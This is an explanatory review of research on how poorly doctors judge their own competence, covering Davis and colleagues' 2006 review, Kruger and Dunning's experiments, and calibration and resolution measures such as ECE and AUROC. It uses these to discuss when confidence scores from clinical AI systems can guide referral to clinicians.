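# What medicine learned about unreliable professional self-assessment and its lessons for AI oversight

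## What self-assessment is and how its accuracy is measured

Self-assessment is a person's own rating of their knowledge, skill or performance. Medicine relies heavily on it because doctors do much of their work unobserved. A family doctor who sees an unfamiliar rash can treat it, look it up or refer the patient to a dermatologist, and the choice depends partly on how sure the doctor feels. For a long time the profession also trusted doctors to judge whether they were still competent and what they needed to learn. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reported that researchers who compared such judgements with outside measures mostly found a weak match. Medicine came to rely more on audit, observed assessment and periodic re-checking.

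An AI system that answers clinical questions can face a similar choice, between answering and handing the case to a clinician. Its developers may base that choice on the system's confidence, which they get by asking it for a number or by reading probabilities from its output. If that confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct, the cases that most need a second look may not get one.

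Psychologists split such decisions into monitoring (judging what one knows) and control (acting on that judgement). *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023) applies this division to doctors. The two can fail separately. For example, people who feel unsure sometimes do not ask for help, because asking takes time and can lower their standing with colleagues. Measures of self-assessment accuracy cover only monitoring.

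### Three questions that people run together

A doctor can judge her overall ability, her rank among colleagues, or whether she is right about a particular patient, and she can do one of these well and another badly. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three corresponding mistakes. Overestimation is thinking you performed better than you did, as when a student who got three out of ten quiz questions right thinks she got five. Overplacement is thinking you rank higher than you do, as when a student thinks he came top but half the class beat him. Overprecision is being too certain of a particular belief, and it comes closest to the question about the single patient. When researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains the true answer, the range contains it less than half the time.

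Errors on the first two questions often run in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks, they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this by imperfect information, without appealing to vanity or modesty. People know too little about their own performance and even less about everyone else's, so they guess scores closer to what they expected beforehand, especially for others. Suppose everyone expects to score 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is so hard that everyone scores 2. A typical participant might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the rest, overestimating her score but underestimating her rank. A survey in which most doctors call themselves above average is therefore weak evidence that they overestimate their diagnostic accuracy.

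Whether a doctor treats a patient, looks something up or refers depends mostly on the third question, because a doctor who knows she is right 90% of the time still has to work out which patients she is wrong about.

### Self-ratings and the standards for checking them

Davis and colleagues sort the self-ratings in medical research into three kinds. In predictive ratings, doctors forecast how they will perform on a coming test. In one study, 311 American family medicine residents marked the score they expected on an examination. In summative ratings, doctors judge a performance they have completed. Twelve residents each interviewed a standardized patient (someone trained to play a patient the same way each time) in an assessment for dementia, then filled in a 17-item checklist on how they had done. In concurrent ratings, doctors identify what they need to learn now. Researchers asked British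 general practitioners working in children's palliative care about their learning needs, and compared the answers with needs that came up in the doctors' own diaries. Most self-ratings cover a skill, a topic or a whole encounter, and few record a doctor's confidence in each of a series of diagnoses.

Checking any self-assessment requires a measure of performance that doesn't depend on the doctor's own opinion, and every available measure has flaws. A common one is supervisors' ratings, but Ward, Gruppen and Regehr (2002) point out in *Measuring Self-assessment* that few studies even report whether the supervisors agree with one another. In one orthopaedic residency, where supervisors gave their ratings at the end of a long rotation, reliability between raters was only 0.27, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.70 among raters who watched a single structured interview. Supervisors may also be judging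 something different from what students judge in themselves. In several studies, supervisors gave most weight to knowledge, while medical students gave more weight to the non-cognitive side of the work. A mismatch between the two ratings could therefore come from a problem with either one.

Assessors agree more easily on short, staged tasks, which is the appeal of the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move through a series of set stations. But a doctor may behave differently there than in everyday practice. Written examinations are also reliable, but they measure little of how doctors work in teams or deal with patients, and they give full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave the Spanish residency examination to four language models, the type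 of AI behind chatbots. Between 13% and 38% of the models' correct answers dismissed at least one wrong option for a clinically unsound reason. Another model graded the reasoning, and it made some mistakes.

Measures from daily practice are not staged. In a chart audit, a reviewer checks patients' records against set criteria, but the records contain only what someone wrote down, so good care with poor notes can look like poor care. Patients can report whether a doctor listened but usually can't judge whether the diagnosis was right. Outcomes can also fail to reveal a wrong diagnosis. Fraundorf and colleagues note that the patient may recover anyway, go to another clinic or die, and the doctor may never learn of the error.

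### Calibration and resolution

Self-assessment can be accurate in two separate ways, both measured against a standard. Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. A calibrated doctor is right on 80% of the diagnoses she gives 80% confidence. Resolution, which computer scientists usually call discrimination, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

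Measuring calibration requires a numerical confidence scale. Medical studies often ask doctors whether they feel "somewhat confident" or "very confident". Fraundorf and colleagues object that such answers cannot reveal overconfidence, because nobody has defined how often a "somewhat confident" doctor should be right.

With numbers in hand, a researcher sorts the cases into groups by confidence. Let $N$ be the number of cases, $N_j$ the number in group $j$, $f_j$ the average confidence in that group, $c_j$ the share of its answers that are right, and $c$ the share right overall. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the two quantities as

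$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (f_j - c_j)^2 \qquad R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j N_j (c_j - c)^2$$

$C$ measures calibration error, so zero is perfect. $R$ measures resolution and grows as the groups differ more in how often they are right. Both are parts of the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The Brier score equals $c(1-c) + C - R$, and lower is better.

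Research on AI mostly reports two relatives of these. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bands, weighted by the number of cases in each:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{N_j}{N}\,|c_j - f_j|$$

Researchers generally call a model well calibrated when its ECE is below 0.05, according to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026). For resolution they use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots, for every possible confidence cut-off, the share of right answers above it against the share of wrong answers above it. The area beneath has a simple meaning. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and the AUROC is the chance that the right one carries more confidence:

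$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(f_{\text{right}} > f_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(f_{\text{right}} = f_{\text{wrong}})$$

A value of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1.0 means it is perfect. Ties count half, which is equivalent to the convention in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images. The tie rule matters for any judge who keeps giving the same number.

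### Three judges with the same accuracy

Suppose three judges each decide 100 cases and get 90 right. Judge A states 90% confidence every time. Judge B states 100% on 50 cases, all of them right, and 80% on the other 50, of which 40 are right. Judge C states 99% every time.

Suppose also that they can refer a case instead of deciding it. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues score a right decision as a gain of $a$, a wrong one as a loss of $b$ and a referral as zero. Deciding is then better than referring only when the chance of being right exceeds $b/(a+b)$. The Spanish examination gives three points for a right answer and deducts one for a wrong one, so its threshold is 25%. If a clinical error does 19 times as much harm as a right decision does good, the threshold is 95%.

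| Judge | ECE | Resolution (R) | AUROC | Brier score | Referrals at a 95% threshold | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.080 | 50 | 0 |
| C | 0.09 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.098 | 0 | 10 |

Pairing each of B's 90 right answers with each of its 10 wrong ones gives 900 pairs. In 500 of them, the right answer has higher confidence (100% versus 80%). The other 400 are ties and count half, so B's AUROC is (500 + 200) / 900, or 0.78.

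Judge A refers every case, which is safe but saves no work. Judge B refers half the cases and catches every error. Judge C, who is overconfident by nine points, refers no cases and misses all ten errors. Anyone who knew C's record could subtract nine points from each of C's ratings, which would make them the same as A's. No such adjustment could make them the same as B's, because C's ratings contain no information about which cases are wrong.

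A person's confidence can also be badly calibrated and still perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Fleming and Lau imagine someone who is right 60% of the time and gives 90% confidence to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one. Her ECE is a very poor 0.38, but her AUROC is a perfect 1.0. A cut-off at 85% confidence would catch all her errors, but someone would have to check her answers against an external standard to know where to put it.

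Judge A also shows a weakness of ECE. A classifier that ignores its inputs and assigns everyone the base rate can achieve an ECE of zero, as *JUCAL* (2026) points out. High accuracy can also hide uninformative confidence scores, as *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes. If C got 98 cases right instead of 90, its ECE would drop to 0.01, but its scores still wouldn't show which two were wrong. ECE can even get worse when predictions improve. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives an example with two cases, one always positive and one always negative. A predictor that gives each a 50% chance of being positive has an ECE of zero. Moving both predictions very slightly in the right direction raises the ECE to almost 0.5.

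AUROC tends to rise when the task gets easier, so comparing AUROC between judges of unequal accuracy can mislead.

Real systems can also do better on calibration or discrimination without doing better on both. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues compared Gemma-3-27B, a general model from Google, with MedGemma-27B, a version with extra medical training. The medical version was 4.7 percentage points less confident on average, and its ECE was 0.026 lower. Its AUROC was practically the same, and it was 2.3 percentage points less accurate. A hospital that looked only at ECE would wrongly conclude that the medical model's confidence scores were better at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tested 12 models on clinical image questions. One way of extracting confidence was among the best at ranking answers on 11 of the models and among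 the worst calibrated on several. The paper recommends favouring discrimination when setting a threshold for abstention (declining to answer), and calibration when showing the confidence score to a clinician.

Researchers on medical expertise disagree about whether doctors need calibration or resolution more. Some see general overconfidence as the main danger. Others, among them the education researchers Kevin Eva and Glenn Regehr, argue that doctors rarely have to judge their overall level and mainly need to notice the cases where they should slow down. Fraundorf and colleagues think both matter, and the example of the three judges supports this view for referral. Resolution limits how many errors a referral rule can catch for a given amount of extra work, while calibration helps whoever sets the rule decide where to put the threshold.

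### Why a correlation across doctors measures neither

Most of the older research on professionals used a different statistic, a correlation across a group. Each person rates themselves, an outsider scores each person, and the researcher computes one correlation between the ratings and the scores for the whole group. Ward and colleagues classified 62 conventional studies from the health professions and the rest of higher education, and 41 of them used this method.

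The correlation cannot show calibration, because adding the same amount to every self-rating leaves it unchanged. If three doctors score 50, 60 and 70 and rate themselves 70, 80 and 90, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though each rating is 20 points too high. The correlation also cannot show resolution, because one overall rating per doctor doesn't record which cases the doctor felt sure about. Fleming and Lau similarly object that a large gap between a single rating and performance may come from a general habit of rating high or low, or from a real inability to judge one's own performance, and researchers cannot tell which from the data.

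The correlation tests whether people place themselves in the same order as the outsider does, which is closest to the question about rank, but it is unreliable even for that. Ward and colleagues imagine four students whom an expert marks 7, 5, 3 and 1 out of 7. All four give themselves a 5, so the correlation is zero. Yet when each student also marks the other three, each puts the group in the expert's order, using a different stretch of the scale. In a second invented example, 100 people out of 120 rate themselves perfectly, ten strong performers grossly underrate themselves and ten weak ones overrate themselves. The correlation falls to 0.236, which a reader would naturally take to mean that hardly anyone in the group can self-assess.

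Twenty-seven of the studies compared group averages, which at least shows whether a group tends to overrate or underrate itself. But individual errors can cancel out, so the averages may agree even when every member's self-assessment is far off.

Ward and colleagues prefer to collect many ratings from each person. In one such study, medical students estimated their scores at each of ten OSCE stations, and the researchers correlated each student's estimates with her actual scores. This measures whether a student knows which stations went well, which is much closer to resolution. However, a student who correctly judges all her work to be middling gets a correlation of zero, because her ratings do not vary. Another version makes the ratings vary by having students rank ten skills from "needs most work" to "needs least work". But a student can rank all ten perfectly without realising that she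 is bad at all of them, and Ward and colleagues regard that realisation as key to safe practice.

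## Trust in the self-directed doctor and the studies that tested it, up to 2006

Continuing medical education long depended on doctors having this kind of insight. Regulators expected doctors to notice where their knowledge had fallen behind and to find courses to fix it. Bajaj (2007), writing from inside the profession in *Outside the (Pill)box*, said doctors are taught during training that they can spot their own deficiencies and use what they notice to improve. According to Tracey, Arroll and colleagues (1997), in *The validity of general practitioners' self assessment of knowledge*, most programmes followed the ideas on self-directed learning of Carl Rogers, a psychologist, and Malcolm Knowles, a writer on adult education.

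American licensing was based on the same belief. By 2006 most state medical boards required doctors to earn continuing medical education credits, and doctors chose the courses. Davis and colleagues report that an American Medical Association certificate for taking part in courses also met the education requirements of the body that accredits hospitals, and that the specialty boards had made self-assessment and lifelong learning one of the four parts of their certification programmes. All of this relied on doctors to pick the right things to study. A doctor who enjoyed cardiology could collect credits in it for years while her knowledge of diabetes went out of date.

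### Codman's end results

Early in the twentieth century Ernest Amory Codman, a Boston surgeon, had proposed a different basis for trusting doctors, as Warshaw (2014) recounted in a presidential address to the American College of Surgeons. Codman's "End Result Idea" was that every hospital should follow each patient long enough to learn whether the treatment had worked and, if not, ask why. In 1911 he opened a 12-bed hospital to try this out. He kept a card on every patient and attributed each imperfect result to one or more causes, such as lack of skill, poor judgement, a wrong diagnosis, a disease nobody could have cured or the patient's refusal of treatment. He then published all 337 cases from the first five years.

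Codman also wanted hospitals to promote surgeons for their results instead of their seniority. He asked colleagues for their complication rates, but none provided them, according to Proto (2015), a medical magazine. In 1914 he resigned from Massachusetts General Hospital in protest. The day the hospital accepted his resignation, he wrote asking to be made surgeon-in-chief, arguing that his patients had done better than his seniors' over the previous ten years. The hospital ignored the letter. In January 1915, at a medical society meeting, he unveiled a six-foot cartoon of an ostrich with its head in the sand, kicking golden eggs to the leaders of Harvard and the hospital. He lost his chairmanship of the society's surgical section and his post at Harvard Medical School, and later that year he gave up the chair of the College's committee on hospital standards. Massachusetts General did not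 take him back until 1929.

Warshaw blames some of this on Codman's manner, and not everyone disliked the idea. *A Study of the "End Result" System* (1918), a favourable review in the British journal The Hospital, said that no hospital had previously had the courage to publish the result of every case it treated. The reviewer thought the chief of a service with 50 to 100 beds could get through the week's cards in an hour.

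Codman's system still left some of the judging to the surgeon. Other people could check whether a patient had recovered, but Codman himself decided whether a bad result came from his own error or from an incurable disease.

### A randomised trial of continuing education

*A randomized trial of continuing medical education* (Sibley, Sackett and colleagues, 1982) tested whether courses improved patient care. The same team described the design in *The impact of continuing education on the quality of patient care* (Rudnick, Fraser and colleagues). They randomly assigned family physicians to receive educational packages or nothing. They measured quality of care by comparing how doctors handled certain conditions with explicit criteria. The packages closely matched those criteria, so scores should have risen if doctors applied what they learned.

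Objective tests confirmed that the doctors learned the material, but the overall quality of their care barely changed. On the topics that interested the doctors most, the control group improved as much as the group with the packages. On the topics they did not prefer, care improved among the doctors who had the packages (P < 0.05) and differed afterward from care in the control group (P = 0.01). Care for conditions that the packages did not cover showed no benefit.

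The trial did not measure self-assessment directly, since a doctor may like a topic without believing that she is weak in it. But credit systems let doctors choose the topics they like, and in this trial teaching made a difference only on topics they would have been less likely to choose. One plausible explanation is that doctors keep up with their favourite subjects anyway. Sibley and colleagues noted the trend towards compulsory continuing education and wrote that it was time to reconsider whether it worked.

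### Self-ratings against test scores

By then researchers had been comparing self-ratings with outside measures for years, mostly in students and trainees. Ward and colleagues summarise two reviews. In 1989 Falchikov and Boud analysed 44 studies from higher education, including medicine, law and engineering, and found an average correlation of 0.39. In 1991 Gordon reviewed 18 studies from the health professions and found correlations from 0.02 to 0.65 for factual knowledge. Six studies had asked people to rate their work overall over a long period, and the highest correlation among them was 0.32, which means that self-ratings accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the outside measure.

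Tracey and her colleagues tested whether experienced doctors judged themselves any better on one specific subject. They asked 100 randomly chosen general practitioners in Auckland, New Zealand, to rate their knowledge of 20 common problems on a nine-point scale, from large gaps to comprehensive knowledge. Three months later, 67 of the doctors took a true-or-false test on thyroid disorders. The researchers had written it with two endocrinologists and seven working general practitioners, and kept only questions that mattered in general practice. Later, 56 of the doctors took a similar test on type 2 diabetes. Another 60 doctors rated their knowledge of sexually transmitted diseases and took a test on them at the start of a course, with no three-month delay between the two.

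The correlations between doctors' ratings of their own knowledge and their test scores were 0.19 for thyroid disorders, 0.21 for diabetes and 0.19 for sexually transmitted diseases. Some doctors who thought they knew a subject well did badly, and some who thought they knew little did well. Noise in the tests explains little of this result. The tests had reliabilities between 0.47 and 0.67, and low reliability reduces any correlation, but the standard correction, which divides each correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, only raises the three figures to between 0.24 and 0.28.

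Tracey and colleagues concluded that programmes that rely on doctors to identify their own needs are likely to be "seriously flawed", but their data do not quite support this. To choose a course, a doctor has to judge whether, for example, her knowledge of thyroid disease is weaker than her knowledge of asthma. The study's correlations compare different doctors on the same subject, so they can be low merely because doctors use the rating scale differently, even if each doctor knows where she is weakest. The doctors rated themselves on 20 subjects, but the researchers tested the original group on only two, too few to tell whether each doctor knew her worst subject.

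### Kruger and Dunning's experiments

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the Cornell University psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) offered an explanation for why the people who most need to learn might not realize it. They argued that in many fields, doing a task well requires the same knowledge as judging whether it has been done well. A person who doesn't know a grammatical rule will break it and see nothing wrong with the sentence.

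They tested Cornell undergraduates in four studies. In one, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of professional comedians. Students in the bottom quarter were on average at the 12th percentile (about 12% of the group scored below them), but they put their ability to recognise what is funny at the 58th. In the other studies, students took tests with definite right answers and then estimated how their scores ranked among their classmates'.

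| Test | Students | Bottom quarter: actual percentile | Bottom quarter: own estimate | Top quarter: actual percentile | Top quarter: own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (law school admission questions) | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Logic (card puzzles) | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

Estimating a percentile means judging other people as well as oneself, so Kruger and Dunning also asked students to estimate their raw scores. Students in the bottom quarter on the card puzzles thought they had solved an average of 5.5 out of ten, but they had solved 0.3. Students in the top quarter on the grammar test estimated their score at 16.9 out of 20, close to the true 16.4. They had underestimated their rank because they thought everyone else had done well too. When these students were brought back to mark five classmates' papers, they raised their estimates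 of their own rank. Students from the bottom quarter marked the same papers less accurately and did not lower their estimates.

In the last study, half of the students spent about ten minutes learning how to solve the card puzzles. All the students then reviewed their own tests and marked the answers they thought were right. In the bottom quarter, trained students judged an average of 9.3 of their ten answers correctly, compared with 3.5 for untrained students. The trained students also lowered their average estimate of their own score from 5.3 to 1.0, while the untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

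The size of the basic effect is still disputed, and Scientific American reports that comparing people by rank grossly exaggerates how much the weakest performers overestimate themselves. The training result is harder to explain by statistics alone, because the test scores were already fixed when the students changed their minds. But the training taught them to solve exactly these puzzles, so the result does not show that weak performers lack a general capacity for self-criticism. It does suggest a problem for self-directed learning, since a doctor who has never learned how the treatment of a disease has changed may be unable to see that she needs a course on it.

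Kruger and Dunning expected their claim to hold where knowing about a subject makes a person good at it, as in grammar or logic, but not where success depends on physical skill, since a bad golfer can see where the ball went. The claim also applies only if people know enough to think they have an answer. They point out that few people imagine they could diagnose acute disseminated encephalomyelitis (a rare inflammation of the brain and spinal cord).

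### The 2006 review

None of those undergraduates was a doctor. Davis and colleagues looked for studies that compared working doctors' self-ratings with an outside measure. They searched five bibliographic databases up to July 2006, along with other search engines, and found 1,083 articles. After they removed duplicates and irrelevant titles, 725 remained. They kept 30 after reading the abstracts and 17 after reading those 30 articles in full. The 17 were published between 1988 and 2005.

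So few studies qualified because of the inclusion rules. At least half of a study's participants had to be practising doctors, residents (doctors in specialist training) or similar professionals, such as nurse practitioners. The study also had to use an outside measure that others could repeat and come from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, which have similar training and education requirements. The reviewers left out studies of medical students and studies that compared one self-report with another. If a study included teaching, they used only data from before it. Even so, eight of the 17 studies covered only doctors in training.

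Three of the studies used two outside measures each, bringing the total to 20 comparisons. Self-ratings had little, no or an inverse relation to the outside measure in 13 of them, and a positive relation in the other seven.

The 13 include Tracey's study and a 1995 study by Stern and colleagues, in which 62 residents in internal medicine rated their ability to appraise research and then appraised a journal article that experts had already reviewed. The correlation between their self-ratings and their performance was 0.15. In *General practitioners' self ratings of skills in evidence based medicine*, Young, Glasziou and Ward (2002) asked 50 Australian general practitioners how well they understood terms used in medical research. An interviewer who did not know their self-ratings then asked them to explain the terms. Their explanations rarely matched their self-ratings and were never better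 than the ratings implied. Some thought that "relative risk" meant one of several risk factors for a disease, such as smoking in heart disease. It means the risk of an outcome in one group divided by the risk in another. This looks like the mechanism that Kruger and Dunning proposed, because a doctor with a clear but mistaken idea of what a term means can honestly say that she understands it.

Leopold, Morgan and colleagues (2005), in *Impact of educational intervention on confidence and competence*, found that more confident clinicians tended to perform worse. They point out that everyone who learns a new procedure must at some point decide that they are qualified to perform it, presumably because they feel confident enough. In their study, 93 practising doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in injecting a knee joint, then injected a simulated knee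 while observers scored them against precise criteria. The correlation between confidence and performance was −0.25 (P = 0.02). Attending a course improved the match, though overconfidence persisted. Kruger and Dunning had expected people to notice their failures in physical skills such as golf, but clinicians may find it harder to see that they have misplaced a needle.

### Where self-ratings agreed with the outside measure

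The clearest positive result came from a study of language. In 2004 Fernandez, Schillinger and colleagues asked 48 American doctors to rate their Spanish and their ability to work with patients from other cultures. Spanish-speaking patients separately reported on how the doctors dealt with them. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of a favourable report were 5.25 times as high for doctors who rated themselves highly. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.59 to 17.27, so the true effect could be modest or very large. The ratings and reports probably agreed because doctors with poor Spanish find out as soon as a conversation breaks down. Chaufan, Karter and colleagues later found moderate agreement between doctors' ratings of their medical Spanish and patients' reports in *Identifying Spanish Language Competent Physicians* (2016), with a weighted kappa of 0.45, where 0 is agreement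 by chance and 1 is perfect.

Doctors' self-assessments were also fairly accurate in narrow specialist subjects. Doctors who felt more comfortable diagnosing smallpox did better on written cases and photographs of it. In a study of 414 paediatricians and paediatric gynaecologists, those who called themselves skilled at recognising child sexual abuse agreed with an expert panel on all seven interpretations of the test cases, compared with five of seven for the rest. Yet on some cases, up to a fifth of those who called themselves skilled disagreed with the panel.

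Two of the studies appear on both sides of the count because their results depended on which outside measure was used. The 12 residents who assessed a standardized patient for dementia agreed with their supervisors on six of seven global ratings but on none of the 17 specific items. In the other study, 22 newly qualified British doctors mostly agreed with their supervisors about their basic clinical skills, but their self-ratings showed no significant correlation with their scores on an OSCE. A doctor's self-assessment and a supervisor's general impression may agree because both rest on the doctor's reputation, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of skill.

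### How much the count can bear

The totals of 13 and seven depend on some debatable classifications. In a study of 55 Canadian primary care doctors, those who thought they were better at detecting hidden emotions were significantly less accurate at diagnosing depression and anxiety. The review counts this study as positive. Reclassifying it would make the totals 14 and six.

The line between "little" relation and a "positive" one is also blurred. In a study of 41 residents, correlations of 0.29 to 0.50 between the residents' assessments and their teachers' counted as positive. Tracey's correlation of 0.19 for thyroid disorders counted as little or none, but its confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.42, so the true relation could be equally strong in both studies. Counting studies this way shows the direction of most results but not the typical size of the relation.

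Davis and his colleagues did not calculate an average effect, because the studies measured such different skills in such different ways. They acknowledged other weaknesses. The studies varied in quality, and some had used statistics wrongly or failed to report which tests they ran. Nine gave no useful description of the people who declined to take part, so volunteers may have differed from other doctors. Only Young's study mentioned hiding the self-ratings from the outside assessor. The reviewers also extracted the data without blinding, so their expectations could have affected how they classified results. They still considered the evidence fairly consistent, because they found poor accuracy across specialties, levels of training and methods of comparison.

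Bajaj objected that many of the outside measures were artificial, because doctors facing an OSCE or a standardized patient use tactics they would never use in practice. A mismatch might only show that doctors are bad at guessing how they will do on strange tests. The objection applies to several of the 13 comparisons, but not to all. In one, actors visited 54 residents as ordinary patients, and the residents' views of themselves as promoters of healthy living had no significant correlation with the counselling they gave. In another, 17 British general practitioners kept diaries of their work in children's palliative care. They had recognised their biomedical needs beforehand but missed eight of the 11 most important needs, which concerned ethics, communication, coping and teamwork.

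Self-assessment tended to be least accurate where performance was poor, which is where accuracy mattered most for safety. For the knee injections, greater confidence went with lower skill. The newly qualified British doctors judged themselves less accurately at the OSCE stations where they did badly. Among the 311 family medicine residents who predicted their examination scores, the lowest quarter recognised their learning needs less well than the others did. The review therefore recommended that doctors and regulators rely more on outside measures, especially for licensing, recertification and patient safety. British and American regulators were already moving in that direction.

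### What colleagues thought

A month before the review appeared, *Self and peer assessment of pediatricians, psychiatrists and medicine specialists* (2006) compared doctors' ratings of themselves with their colleagues' ratings, without a staged test. Each of 304 specialists filled in a 38-item questionnaire about their own patient management, clinical assessment, professional development and communication. Eight colleagues were to fill in the same questionnaire about each doctor, and the researchers had 2,306 of these peer assessments. Doctors whom colleagues placed in the lowest quarter tended to rate themselves 30 to 40 percentile ranks too high, while those in the highest quarter rated themselves 30 to 40 ranks too low. The pattern was the same in all three specialties and on all four subjects.

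The specialists' gaps are what one would expect if doctors at every level had only a faint idea of where their colleagues would place them, so they don't show that weak doctors are especially blind to their faults. The lowest quarter is on average at about the 12th or 13th percentile. If self-ratings were unrelated to colleagues' ratings, these doctors would on average rank in the middle on their own ratings, 37.5 percentile points too high, and the top quarter would rank 37.5 points too low. A correlation of 0.2, close to the figures from Auckland, would produce gaps of about 30 points.

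## What doctors can and cannot judge about themselves, from 2001 to now

The opposite errors of the weakest and strongest specialists are an example of regression to the mean, which also affects Kruger and Dunning's results. Suppose everyone in a group guesses that they are at the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter is on average at percentile 12.5, so its members overestimate their rank by an average of 47.5 points. The top quarter averages 87.5, so its members underestimate theirs by an average of 27.5. The weakest people seem by far the most deluded, although everyone made the same guess and has the same level of insight.

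In practice, guesses rise a little with skill. If people at percentile $P$ guess $a + b(P-50)$ on average, their error is

$$(a-50) - (1-b)(P-50)$$

The first term is a tendency to guess above the middle, which is the same for everyone. The second term makes weak performers guess too high and strong ones too low whenever $b$ is less than 1. With $a = 66$ and $b = 0.11$, the formula comes within a point of the average guesses of both the bottom and the top quarter on Kruger and Dunning's grammar test. These two averages therefore can't show whether weak students had less insight than strong ones. The fit doesn't prove that their insight was equal either, since a straight line can pass through any two points.

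Some researchers had suggested that weak medical students overrate themselves to protect their egos. In 2002, Ward and colleagues replied that the same pattern would appear if the self-ratings were random numbers.

Later researchers looked for evidence that could separate the two explanations. If weak performers have a special blindness, their self-ratings should scatter more widely than other people's, or the line relating self-ratings to scores should bend at the low end. Gignac and Zajenkowski checked for both in 2020, using people's ratings of their own intelligence and their scores on a reasoning test. They found little sign of either and concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact. However, each person gave only one overall rating, so the data could not show whether weak performers are worse at spotting individual mistakes, as Kruger and Dunning proposed. Regression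 to the mean also does not explain Kruger and Dunning's training result.

Fraundorf and colleagues still call the pattern robust, citing studies of medicine, grammar and face recognition. It does appear in many fields, but regression to the mean would produce it there anyway, so its frequency is weak evidence about its cause.

### How much of the mismatch comes from the measure

Regression explains how a weak correlation affects the top and bottom quarters. The correlation itself is weak partly because the external standards are unreliable. Even perfectly accurate self-ratings can't be expected to correlate with a supervisor's ratings by more than the square root of those ratings' reliability. In the orthopaedic residency where reliability was 0.27, that limit was 0.52. The highest correlation Gordon's 1991 review found for overall self-ratings was 0.32. If the supervisors in that study were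 as inconsistent as the orthopaedic ones, the true correlation would be about 0.62.

Ward and colleagues describe a study in which students assessed their own interviews with a standardized patient. Correcting for disagreement among the experts raised the average correlation from 0.43 to 0.58. The correction makes much less difference for doctors who took written tests, such as the general practitioners in Auckland.

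Another reason is that students and assessors may be using different criteria. At a medical university in southern Africa, students wrote their own assessment criteria at the start of a family medicine rotation. At the end, their self-ratings correlated 0.74 with the faculty's ratings on the same criteria. In another study, family practice residents interviewed a standardized patient, rated themselves, and then rated four videotaped interviews of varying quality. The researchers used the tape ratings to estimate how generously each resident marked and adjusted the self-ratings to match, but the adjusted ratings agreed with the experts' ratings no better than the original ones had. Hodges, Regehr and Martin reanalysed the data in a 2001 article whose title borrowed Kruger and Dunning's phrase to call novice physicians "unskilled and unaware of it".

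People also seem to judge their peers better than themselves. Ward and colleagues cite six publications that report this, and suggest that people can recognise good and bad work but are unable or unwilling to apply the same standards to their own. If self-ratings and peer ratings are both compared with the same external standard, noise in that standard cannot explain why self-ratings do worse. However, it takes a large sample to show that two correlations differ, and few of these studies had one. Even so, better measurement would probably make doctors' overall self-ratings look mediocre instead of very poor.

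### Noticing trouble with a particular question

Eva and Regehr thought researchers had been testing the wrong ability. They distinguished self-assessment, an overall judgement of one's ability in a field, from self-monitoring, a sense, in the moment, of whether one can handle the problem at hand.

In *Knowing when to look it up*, Eva and Regehr (2007) gave people a computer test in which they had to produce answers instead of choosing from a list. As in older studies, participants predicted how many questions they would get right, but the researchers also recorded what they did during the test. Participants took longer over questions they went on to answer wrongly. When they could skip questions, they skipped ones they were likely to get wrong, and when they could choose topics, they tended to start with their strongest.

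*Exploring the divergence between self-assessment and self-monitoring* (Eva and Regehr, 2011) reports two further studies in which overall self-assessments again correlated poorly with performance. But performance was strongly related to whether participants chose to answer or defer a question, how long they took to decide, and how confident they were in their answers.

To judge whether someone was right to skip a question, a tester has to find out whether they would have answered it correctly. Fraundorf and colleagues describe a method that the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith developed for this. In the first round, people lose money for wrong answers but nothing for blanks. In the second, they must answer every question. They are much less likely to be right on the questions they first left blank. Fraundorf and colleagues propose a similar test of whether doctors know when to look something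 up.

Eva and Regehr's participants answered trivia questions with little at stake. Researchers later looked for the same signs in a sitting of the Medical Council of Canada's qualifying examination. Candidates whose first answer to a question was wrong had spent longer on it and were more likely to flag it for another look and to change their answer. These differences were largest among the strongest candidates. This gives some support to Kruger and Dunning's idea that weaker performers are worse at noticing their errors, without relying on anyone's estimate of their own rank. However, strong candidates make most of their mistakes on hard questions, which would slow anyone down, so question difficulty may explain part of the difference.

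Fraundorf and colleagues support the view that people guess how well they know something from clues, such as how easily an answer comes to mind and how much else comes with it. Cognitive psychologists mostly reject the idea that people can sense the strength of their knowledge directly. The clue-based view would explain why people judge themselves better on single questions than in overall ratings. A particular question supplies fresh clues, but for an overall rating, a doctor has to combine half-remembered impressions of thousands of cases.

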